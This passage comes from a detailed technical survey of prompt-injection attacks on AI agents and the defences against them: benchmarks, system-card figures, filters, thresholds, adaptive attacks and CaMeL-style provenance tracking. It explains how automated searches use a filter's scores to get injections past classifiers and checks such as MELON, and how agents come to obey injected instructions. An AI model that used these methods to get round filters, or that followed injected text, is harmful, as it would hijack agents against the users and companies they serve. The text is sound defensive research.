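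*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees each reply and changes its approach. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker can't wear it down over a long conversation. In the first round alone, attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time. Over all 15 rounds, the rate was 8.3–19.0%, depending on the defending model.

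This result shows how little a one-shot test can reveal, but not how much of the increase came from adapting. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker that learns nothing will still succeed at least once in 15 tries about 14% of the time. To isolate the effect of adaptation, a tester would need a second attacker that also gets 15 tries but never sees the replies.

Here too, similar averages can hide large differences between models. Attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, rates that Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent overall. In one scenario, though, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The number of published transcripts implies 15 runs per model in each scenario, so those rates would be 9 successes and 1. That scenario would account for 9 of the 26 successful attacks on Opus, and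 without it the rate against Opus would fall to 5.7%. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the 60% figure is 36% to 80%.

Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A developer who tests with only one attacking model may therefore miss more than half of the attacks that several would find together.

Replaying old attacks is much cheaper than running a new contest, but the score depends on which models those attacks originally worked on. A benchmark made mostly of attacks that worked on weak models will make a strong model look nearly immune. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, depending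 on the model.

Older benchmarks with attacks built from templates can be even easier for a model to resist. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed LLMail-Inject attacks on GPT-5, 22.8% succeeded, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks. Contestants had written the attack emails for other models, so attacks adapted to GPT-5 would presumably have succeeded more often.

### System cards from September 2026

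AI developers report safety tests in a system card, which they publish with a new model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The executive summary of Anthropic's card compares the model with Opus 5 but gives no rates, so Opus 5's results are a useful starting point. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes those results from Anthropic's earlier card.

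| Test | Previous model | Newer model | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | Successes per query |
| Gray Swan attacks, in OpenAI's card | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios |
| Gray Swan attacks, in Anthropic's card | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% | Chance of success within 15 attempts |

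OpenAI reports the first test as a defender success rate, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. In the Gray Swan test it fell by a factor of only about three. The different units explain little of this gap. If tries were independent, OpenAI's internal rates would imply that the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 tries fell from 44% to 3.1%, which is still a 14-fold drop.

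A more likely explanation is that OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train Astra and to run the internal test. A model trained against one attacker can learn to resist it without becoming equally resistant to others. The Gray Swan attacks came from people in public contests, so the 8.5% is probably the better guide to how Astra would handle attacks from outside OpenAI.

OpenAI tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra, so the 8.5% result reflects the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI doesn't describe Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that way, so some of the drop from 27.0% could come from protections that Sol lacked in the test.

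Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, although both come from Gray Swan attacks and allow 15 attempts. The tests evidently differ, since GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the contests in the first quarter and April of 2026, while the Japanese site TechFeed describes Anthropic's version as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

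Both tests included Sol, which allows a rough comparison between Opus 5 and Astra. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in one test, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in the other. This suggests that Opus 5 resists such attacks better than Astra, but only if Sol is equally weak relative to other models in both sets of attacks. Jain and colleagues' results cast doubt on that, because their ranking of models changed between scenarios.

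With only 28 scenarios, even the 2.0% is compatible with a serious weakness. Attackers might succeed 2% of the time in every scenario, or 56% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27. The difference matters to a customer whose agent does the work in that one scenario, so developers should publish results for each scenario.

Both companies are also replaying attacks that people wrote for earlier models. Making 15 attempts from a fixed set is a different test from facing 15 attempts by someone who is watching Astra or Opus respond. Gray Swan shares successful attacks with the developers of the affected models, which helps them fix weaknesses. If a developer trains on those attacks, later tests with similar ones may overstate how well its model resists new kinds of attack.

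Benchmarks change too often for long-term comparisons. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores, and TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced Gray Swan's earlier benchmark for the same reason. The fall in the single-attempt attack success rate from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5 therefore reflects a change of test as well as a change of model. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable because Anthropic reports both on the same benchmark.

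Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) claims that Opus 5.5 had results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The card's summary also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so those results may overstate the risk to customers who have the safeguards switched on.

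## Filtering: how it works, how to test it and how it fails

Many of the safeguards companies put around a model are filters. A filter does not change the model, so a company can add one to a model it rents from somebody else.

### Where a filter can sit

A filter on user input checks only what the user types. It can catch direct injections and jailbreaks, but not instructions on a web page that the agent opens later.

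To catch indirect injection, a filter has to read tool output, which means every email, web page and file the agent fetches. Much of this text contains legitimate instructions. A filter can't tell from the sentence alone whether "Please send Anna the figures by Friday" is a request the user wants the agent to handle or a stranger's attempt to get the figures.

A filter on the model's output reads the reply and any tool call the model proposes. It can look for signs of damage, such as a password in the reply or an unfamiliar address in an email. By then the model has already followed the injected instruction, so the filter has to act before the tool runs.

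A system can have filters at all three points, though each adds delay and false alarms of its own.

### What each kind reads and how it decides

The simplest filter is a phrase list, which holds strings or regular expressions (patterns that match many variants of a string) and flags any text that matches. The baseline in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) is a set of 26 such detectors. An input counts as detected if the software blocks or flags it, or if its overall risk score reaches 0.5. Phrase lists are fast, and an operator can see exactly why one flagged an email. But they miss paraphrases and text in other languages, as the web scans did.

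A trained classifier is usually a small language model that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It reads a text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, timed the open classifiers of that year at 4 to 16 milliseconds per text.

Another option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. Such a judge can consider the user's request, which may help with cases like the email about Anna. But it is slow. GPT-4o took about eight seconds per text in Li and Liu's tests. The judge also has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it.

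Cleaners remove or rewrite the suspicious part of a text and pass on the rest, so the user doesn't lose a whole email because of one bad line. But they may delete something the user needs. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method, in which a language model paraphrases all outside text. Paraphrasing can break up the odd strings of tokens that algorithms produce to control a model. It is less effective against an instruction in plain English, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

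Other detectors use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Dong and colleagues trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probe returns its score before the model writes anything, but it needs the model's activations, which customers of a closed model can't access. However, a probe on the small open model Qwen3-8B did about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did, so a company could run a small open model alongside a closed one to check for injections.

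These probes also showed that an agent can obey an injection even when its activations clearly indicate one. Dong and colleagues therefore inserted a short warning into the model's reasoning when the probe score was high. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B. With this design, a false alarm should add some extra reasoning rather than block an email.

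### Choosing a threshold

Most filters other than simple phrase lists produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a text counts as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. An office that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day would lose 500 of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 10 at a rate of 0.1%. Because injections are rare in ordinary mail, most of the blocked emails would be harmless at either rate.

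Researchers often report the AUC (or AUROC) so that they don't have to pick a threshold. This is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable filter. Suppose detector A scores every attack higher than 95% of harmless texts but lower than the remaining 5%. Detector B scores 90% of attacks higher than all harmless texts but can't distinguish the other 10% of attacks from harmless texts. Both have an AUC of 0.95. If the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%, detector B catches 90% of attacks and detector A catches none.

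In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors by how well they ranked attacks above harmless text and by their decisions at low false-positive rates. Classifiers built on transformers, the architecture behind language models, did best overall, but no type of detector was best in every test. A simple detector based on word use was competitive on the benchmark with the most misleading harmless text. Akinrele and Gowda also warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attack.

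The right threshold also depends on the length of the text. InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own classifier, can process at most 512 tokens at once, so a 5,000-token report must be split into about ten pieces. If each harmless piece has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm is enough to block the report, the filter will block almost 10% of harmless reports.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports thresholds for DeFuse, a detector for injections that wait for a trigger. The thresholds that gave a 5% false-positive rate on Enron emails were 0.8985 for 100-word extracts and 0.9379 for whole documents. The researchers kept these thresholds for other collections, including Wikipedia. On the short extracts, DeFuse's AUC was at least 0.9996 in every unfamiliar collection. A detector for one narrow kind of attack can therefore work on new kinds of document, although this test did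 not vary the attacks.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Over-defence is a filter's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. For example, a filter that has learned to associate the word "ignore" with attacks may flag a programmer's question about whether it's safe to ignore a warning.

Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this. They compared word frequencies in attacks and in ordinary requests to list possible trigger words, then had GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini used the 113 remaining words to write 339 sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. People checked that all the sentences were harmless.

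| Filter | NotInject sentences passed | Ordinary harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

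All three columns are needed to judge a filter, because one that never flagged anything would score 100% in the first two. PromptGuard caught 97.1% of attacks, but it passed only 3 of the 339 NotInject sentences and flagged nearly three quarters of ordinary harmless text. LlamaGuard 3 passed almost all the harmless text but missed most attacks.

To reduce over-defence in InjecGuard, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts with those tokens, and retrained the classifier from scratch with the texts included. InjecGuard's score on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks it caught also rose slightly.

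NotInject may overstate how well InjecGuard handles harmless text written by people. Li and Liu used no over-defence dataset in training, which they count as a strength, but the same model wrote the extra training texts and the NotInject sentences, apparently from the same prompt, and both sets combine one to three suspicious words. InjecGuard still flagged 14% of ordinary harmless text, which would be far too much for a mailbox. These results are for 2024 products, some of which have newer versions.

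### Classifiers on unfamiliar data

Developers usually test a classifier on a held-back part of the datasets they trained it on, so it can score well by learning what each dataset looks like. If every Enron email in the data is harmless and every text from some jailbreak collection is an attack, the classifier can tell them apart by formatting alone.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, measured the size of this problem. He gathered 18 datasets with 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text. He trained linear probes on the activations of several open models, then compared the usual test with one that holds out a whole dataset for testing.

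For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on datasets the probe hadn't been trained on. This means the share of pairs in which a harmless text scored higher than an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a sample came from 96.6% of the time, which supports Fomin's explanation that the probes partly learned to recognise datasets. Standard remedies, such as giving some samples more weight in training, didn't close the gap.

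These figures are for Fomin's probes and may not apply to commercial classifiers, but any developer who pools public datasets and splits them at random runs the same risk. Accuracy on unfamiliar data also depended on which token's activations the probe read. When Fomin left the LLMail-Inject emails out of training, the probe classified 71% of them correctly if it read the activations at the last token of the user's message, and 29% if it read them a few tokens later.

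Dong and colleagues' probes did better on unfamiliar attacks. With new attacks, task environments and agent instructions, their AUCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models. A probe trained on AgentDojo also reached 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks. One likely reason is that the attacks and harmless turns came from the same simulated offices and workspaces, so recognising the dataset did not help to tell them apart. But emails from real companies may differ from these benchmarks more than the benchmarks differ from each other.

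A good test uses data from sources the developer didn't train on, and sets the threshold before anyone looks at the results. The Gate AI evaluation, described in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), does both and also removes duplicates across datasets. For a company that buys a filter, its own mail is probably the most useful set of harmless test examples.

### Attacks built for the filter

All the tests above use attacks that existed before the filter or were not written to beat it. Zhan and colleagues studied attackers who know the defence. They attacked eight defences: a trained classifier, a language-model judge, a perplexity filter (which flags text that a language model finds improbable), paraphrasing, three changes to the prompt, and extra training for the model. They tested two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, in 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark.

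Zhan and colleagues had full access to the internals of the agents and the filters. They ran an algorithm that used this access to compute a string that made the agent more likely to call the attacker's tool and the filter less likely to detect the attack. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence they tested on either agent.

The trained classifier had caught 61% of the original attacks. When attacks used the new strings, it caught 1% of those on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent. The perplexity filter caught 65% of attacks that used the usual gibberish strings, but about 1% once the algorithm favoured readable text.

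Some of the increase in success must have come from the computed strings making the Llama agent itself much easier to hijack, since only 9% of the original attacks succeeded against it when it was undefended. Outside attackers rarely have such complete access. Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations of defences or measure how much ordinary work each defence blocked.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) went further, with bigger models and attacks that mostly don't need access to a model's internals. It covers twelve defences, two of which, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, released the study in October 2025, and it is on the programme of the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

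| Approach | Defences | Highest attack success rates reported in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that reinforce the intended task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71–94% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every trial for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

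Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2%, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on the same benchmark. The rates for different defences aren't comparable, because Nasr and colleagues followed each developer's own test procedure where they could.

The detectors in the last row of the table check a model's behaviour instead of judging the text. Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret word and includes the suspect text in the prompt. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably distracted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text. Both methods assume that the attacker doesn't know about the check. Against MELON on one open model, the automated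 search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% when the attacker did.

### How the searches worked

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one works, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. In one version, gradients guide the changes. In another, a language model learns from rewards to write better attacks. For the filters, the researchers used a third version, in which a language model selects, combines and rewrites earlier attempts. This attack had up to 800 queries per scenario and received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each one.

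These are the results for the filters and MELON on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries to first success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
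| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attack themselves, using a standard AgentDojo template, so its column doesn't show what the filters' developers had claimed. The medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded.

PIGuard, which seems to be a later release of InjecGuard, resisted the search best. But the agent completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Part of PIGuard's protection may come from withholding so much text that the agent can't do its job. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion, but it stopped almost no attacks.

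With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI. The higher rate with Protect AI doesn't show that the filter made things worse, because there were only about 80 scenarios and the researchers excluded some in which Protect AI had misclassified the secret that the attacker wanted as an attack and deleted it.

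Many of the successful attack texts weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user. A filter could catch them only by wrongly flagging harmless text much more often. Encoded content also passed deployed filters in 2026.

Nasr and colleagues say that combining filters doesn't solve the problem, though they give no separate figures for combinations. The combined defences in LLMail-Inject's second phase held up better, perhaps because contestants there received no confidence scores.

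### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. According to the study, participants beat every challenge.

Success rates per submission were much lower, and they weren't always lower with a defence than without one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. In another challenge, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard can't have made the agent more likely to follow injected instructions, so the increase probably arose because different people attempted the two versions, or because some of them reused a text that had already worked. Several model-and-defence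 pairs have a published rate of 0.0%. If someone did beat each of those pairs, fewer than 1 in 2,000 submissions against each one succeeded.

In the 29 scenarios where people could be compared with the automated search, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

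### Why 99% may not be enough

Willison, among others, argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks isn't good enough for security. The argument has five premises:

1. The filter misses 1% of attacks.
2. An attacker can make many attempts at little cost.
3. The attempts vary enough for some of them to fall within the missed 1%.
4. One success is enough to do the damage.
5. Nothing behind the filter stops an injection that gets past it.

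If all five hold, a persistent attacker will eventually succeed.

The 1% miss rate is probably too low, because it usually comes from testing the filter on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues found much higher miss rates when the attacks were new.

Anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's classifier, test any number of attacks on it without the defender knowing, and send only a text that passes. The attacker still won't know whether the agent will obey the text, but can send it to every company that uses the same filter.

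Some attacks need to succeed only once, such as stealing a password or triggering a large payment. But a business that plants recommendations for itself on thousands of pages needs many of them to work, so it loses nearly all the benefit if a filter removes 99% of them.

The last premise is often false because the model may not follow the injected instructions, as happened with most of the emails that the defences missed in LLMail-Inject. A company can also deliberately make the premise false by limiting what an agent may do after reading outside text.

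### Replies in defence of filters

Defenders of filters can answer that retries are costly or attract notice. Suppose a mail provider blocks any sender after five flagged emails, and each injected email has an independent 1% chance of passing. A sender then has about a 5% chance of getting one through before the block. With 100 accounts, the chance rises to 99%, but someone has to create and pay for those accounts. Many real attackers also get far less feedback than was available to the searches in Nasr and colleagues' study. Limiting retries by blocking senders requires the provider to act on the filter's alarms. Most alarms will be false, so the provider will also block some innocent senders.

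Another argument for filtering is that most observed attacks are crude. The web scans support this, though they are most likely to miss hidden attacks. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but their results vary by filter. PIGuard cut the success rate of the fixed attack on Gemini from 30% to zero, while PromptGuard and Model Armor barely changed it. GPT-5 Mini resisted that attack every time without a filter, so adding one could not improve the result. A filter that targets crude attacks is therefore most useful for older or weaker models, and a buyer should check that it stops even crude attacks.

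A company can also put a filter in front of an existing assistant without redesigning it or deciding in advance what each piece of data may influence. But if the filter cuts the share of tasks the assistant completes from 74% to 39%, the lost work may cost the company more than a redesign would.

The strongest reply seems to be that a filter might catch misleading text that breaks no access rule, such as the hidden line in a CV that manipulates only that candidate's own score. A filter is less likely to catch false claims about the candidate's experience, because they contain no instruction.

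The case against filters is strongest when a single mistake would be serious and no other defense is in place, as with an agent that can move money. It is much weaker when the filter only has to reduce the number of attacks that reach a system with other limits.

### Google Workspace's layers

Google uses filters in this second way for Gemini in Workspace, its office suite, which includes Gmail and Docs. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, says in an April post, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that indirect injection isn't a problem one can solve and move on from.

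The system combines trained classifiers, language models told to look for attacks, and extra training that teaches Gemini to ignore commands in data. It also has what Gavish calls deterministic defences, which use ordinary code to ask the user to confirm actions, clean up web addresses, and restrict which tools the agent may use one after another.

Google looks for new attacks by using its own testers, running automated attacks, rewarding outside researchers, and reading public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, and add it to a catalogue. Software then generates many variants. Google uses some to retrain the classifiers and keeps others for testing. Engineers also use this material to revise the language models' instructions.

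Retraining takes time, so Google can respond to an urgent attack with a regular expression that blocks it. A phrase list suits this job well because it only has to stop one known attack until the slower defences are updated. Nasr and colleagues kept the defences fixed throughout each attacker's search. A provider that updates its filters can make an attacker start again, provided it finds out about the attack.

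Google checks whether a change helps by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with the defence on and then off. This is better than testing a classifier alone, because it measures what the filter adds to a model that may already resist the attack. But if the training and test variants come from the same original attacks, the results could overstate how well the defence works against new attacks, for the reason Fomin's work shows.

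Gavish doesn't publish any attack success rates or false-positive rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes. The post's only percentage is a 75% boost in generating synthetic test data, which doesn't measure how many attacks get through. Only the filters and the model's own training depend on recognising an attack, unlike the confirmation requests and the restrictions on tools.

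## Tracking provenance inside one agent

Provenance tracking restricts what each piece of data may affect, based on where it came from. It applies the same kind of restriction as Google's limits on tools, but to individual pieces of data. A softer version only tells the model where text came from and relies on the model to behave accordingly.

### Telling the model where text came from

Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so that the model can more easily tell where it came from. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to give some sources more authority than others, so that an order on a web page counts for less than one from the user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such defences rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

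Both methods give the model information about provenance, but they don't control how the model uses it, so injected text can get the model to ignore the mark. For example, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks almost always beat Spotlighting.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an agent that uses both versions. Its prompt includes instructions for the model to help track provenance, and a separate layer of code checks each destination even if someone has manipulated the model. The paper argues against putting all the rules in the prompt because attackers manipulate how the agent interprets its rules.

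### Labels and sink checks

The enforced version attaches a label to each value in ordinary software, where injected text can't change the label. Information-flow control enforces rules about which labelled data may reach which sinks. A sink is a point where data has an effect outside the model, such as the recipient field of an email. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model behind information-flow control in 1976.

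Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the value. If the system computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, it combines their labels:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The symbol ⊔, or "join", stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For the two parts, this means:

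- T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A result is trusted only if all its inputs are trusted, and a person may read it only if they may read every input. For example, if Alice, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

A language model's output normally gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced which words.

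Before a tool runs, code compares the labels with the rules for that tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules that they think cover most practical cases:

| Rule | Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted action | The decision to call the tool, and any argument the operator marks as sensitive, has integrity T | Outside text causing the action |
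| Permitted flow | recipients ⊆ readers(data) | Data reaching someone who may not read it |

Permitted flow alone limits the damage an injection can do but doesn't stop the injection. An attacker could still make the agent send a document to someone who already has access to it. Neither rule checks for signs of an attack, so a harmless email from a stranger gets the same label as a malicious one.

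Under these rules, once a simple agent reads a stranger's email, its whole context is untrusted, and for the rest of the task it can't take any action that requires trust. When Costa and colleagues at Microsoft added labels and checks to a basic agent running on GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo's Slack tasks that it completed fell from 93% to 20%. To be useful, the agent needs a way to handle untrusted text without reading it.

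### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design with two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model, which has the tools, issues a command to fetch the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and returns only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the output as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to show VAR2 to the user, without ever having received the text of the email or the summary.

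Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and pass it on, because an answer from the list can't contain an injected instruction.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model would undo the protection. It also doesn't help if someone persuades the user to paste hostile text into the request.

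Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another weakness, which Willison acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The pattern protects the choice of action but not the values used in it. If the privileged model requests Bob's address from some meeting notes, an injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. That address is stored in a variable, VAR2, and the privileged model sends the document to it as planned without reading the variable's contents.

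### How CaMeL handles a request

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, adds labels to the two models. They presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Going by Willison's description and that of Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it works in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any outside data.
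2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, it calls the quarantined model, which returns a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and carries them over to any value that the program computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

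Outside text can't add a step to the program, because the program is already written when the text arrives. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. The text can still supply values and affect which of the program's branches runs.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the audit report to the address in Anna's latest message, and to show them a summary of the message. The privileged model might write this:

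```
message = latest_message(sender="Anna")
address = ask_quarantined("Which address should get the report?", message, EmailAddress)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this", message, Text)
report  = open_file("Audit report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
show_user(summary)
```

Besides the user, only Anna and a colleague called Ben may read the report. The company's policy allows the email to be sent if the recipient may read the attachment, and otherwise requires asking the user. Anna's message contains text forwarded from a stranger.

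In the benign run, the message gives Ben's address. The interpreter labels the address as coming from Anna's message, finds that Ben may read the report, and sends it. The user sees an accurate summary.

In another run, the forwarded text contains an instruction to give an outsider's address, and the quarantined model complies. The program is the same, but *address* now holds the wrong value. Because the outsider isn't a permitted reader of the report, the interpreter stops and prompts the user for approval. If the user refuses, the model has complied with the injection, but the system hasn't been compromised. Under Willison's original pattern, the report would have gone to the outsider.

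This protection depends on the policy. If the attacker named a colleague who is allowed to read the report but wasn't supposed to get it now, the email would go out. If Ben were a new external auditor, the user would be asked a question in the benign run too, and would have to notice which of two unfamiliar addresses was wrong. A stricter policy that accepted only addresses from trusted sources would stop both runs, because both addresses come from the same message.

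In the last run, the injection does not change the address but makes the quarantined model write that the audit found no problems. The report goes to Ben, and the user reads a false summary. No flow rule is broken, since the user may read the message and the program would have shown a summary of it anyway. Costa and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an email makes the model return an empty summary. They note that a policy could also require trusted content. But an accurate summary of the same message has the same label as a false one, so the policy would block both.

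The same limit applies when the user leaves a decision to a document's contents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a benchmark task in which the agent reads a file and makes the payment it requests, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The paper reports that this was one of two injections counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's developers consider it outside the threats the system is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review, and the benchmark's scoring code mistook the quotation for a successful attack.

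### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of utility in CaMeL's original evaluation as comparatively modest. Other groups have since run CaMeL and found that it completed few tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, adapted CaMeL's published code to run all of AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues ran only the banking tasks, with CaMeL's policies on and off. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated cases.

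| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

In the generated cases, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, 7.5% with the filter PromptArmor and 17.5% with no defence. Utility was 27.5% with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference in utility is far too large to be.

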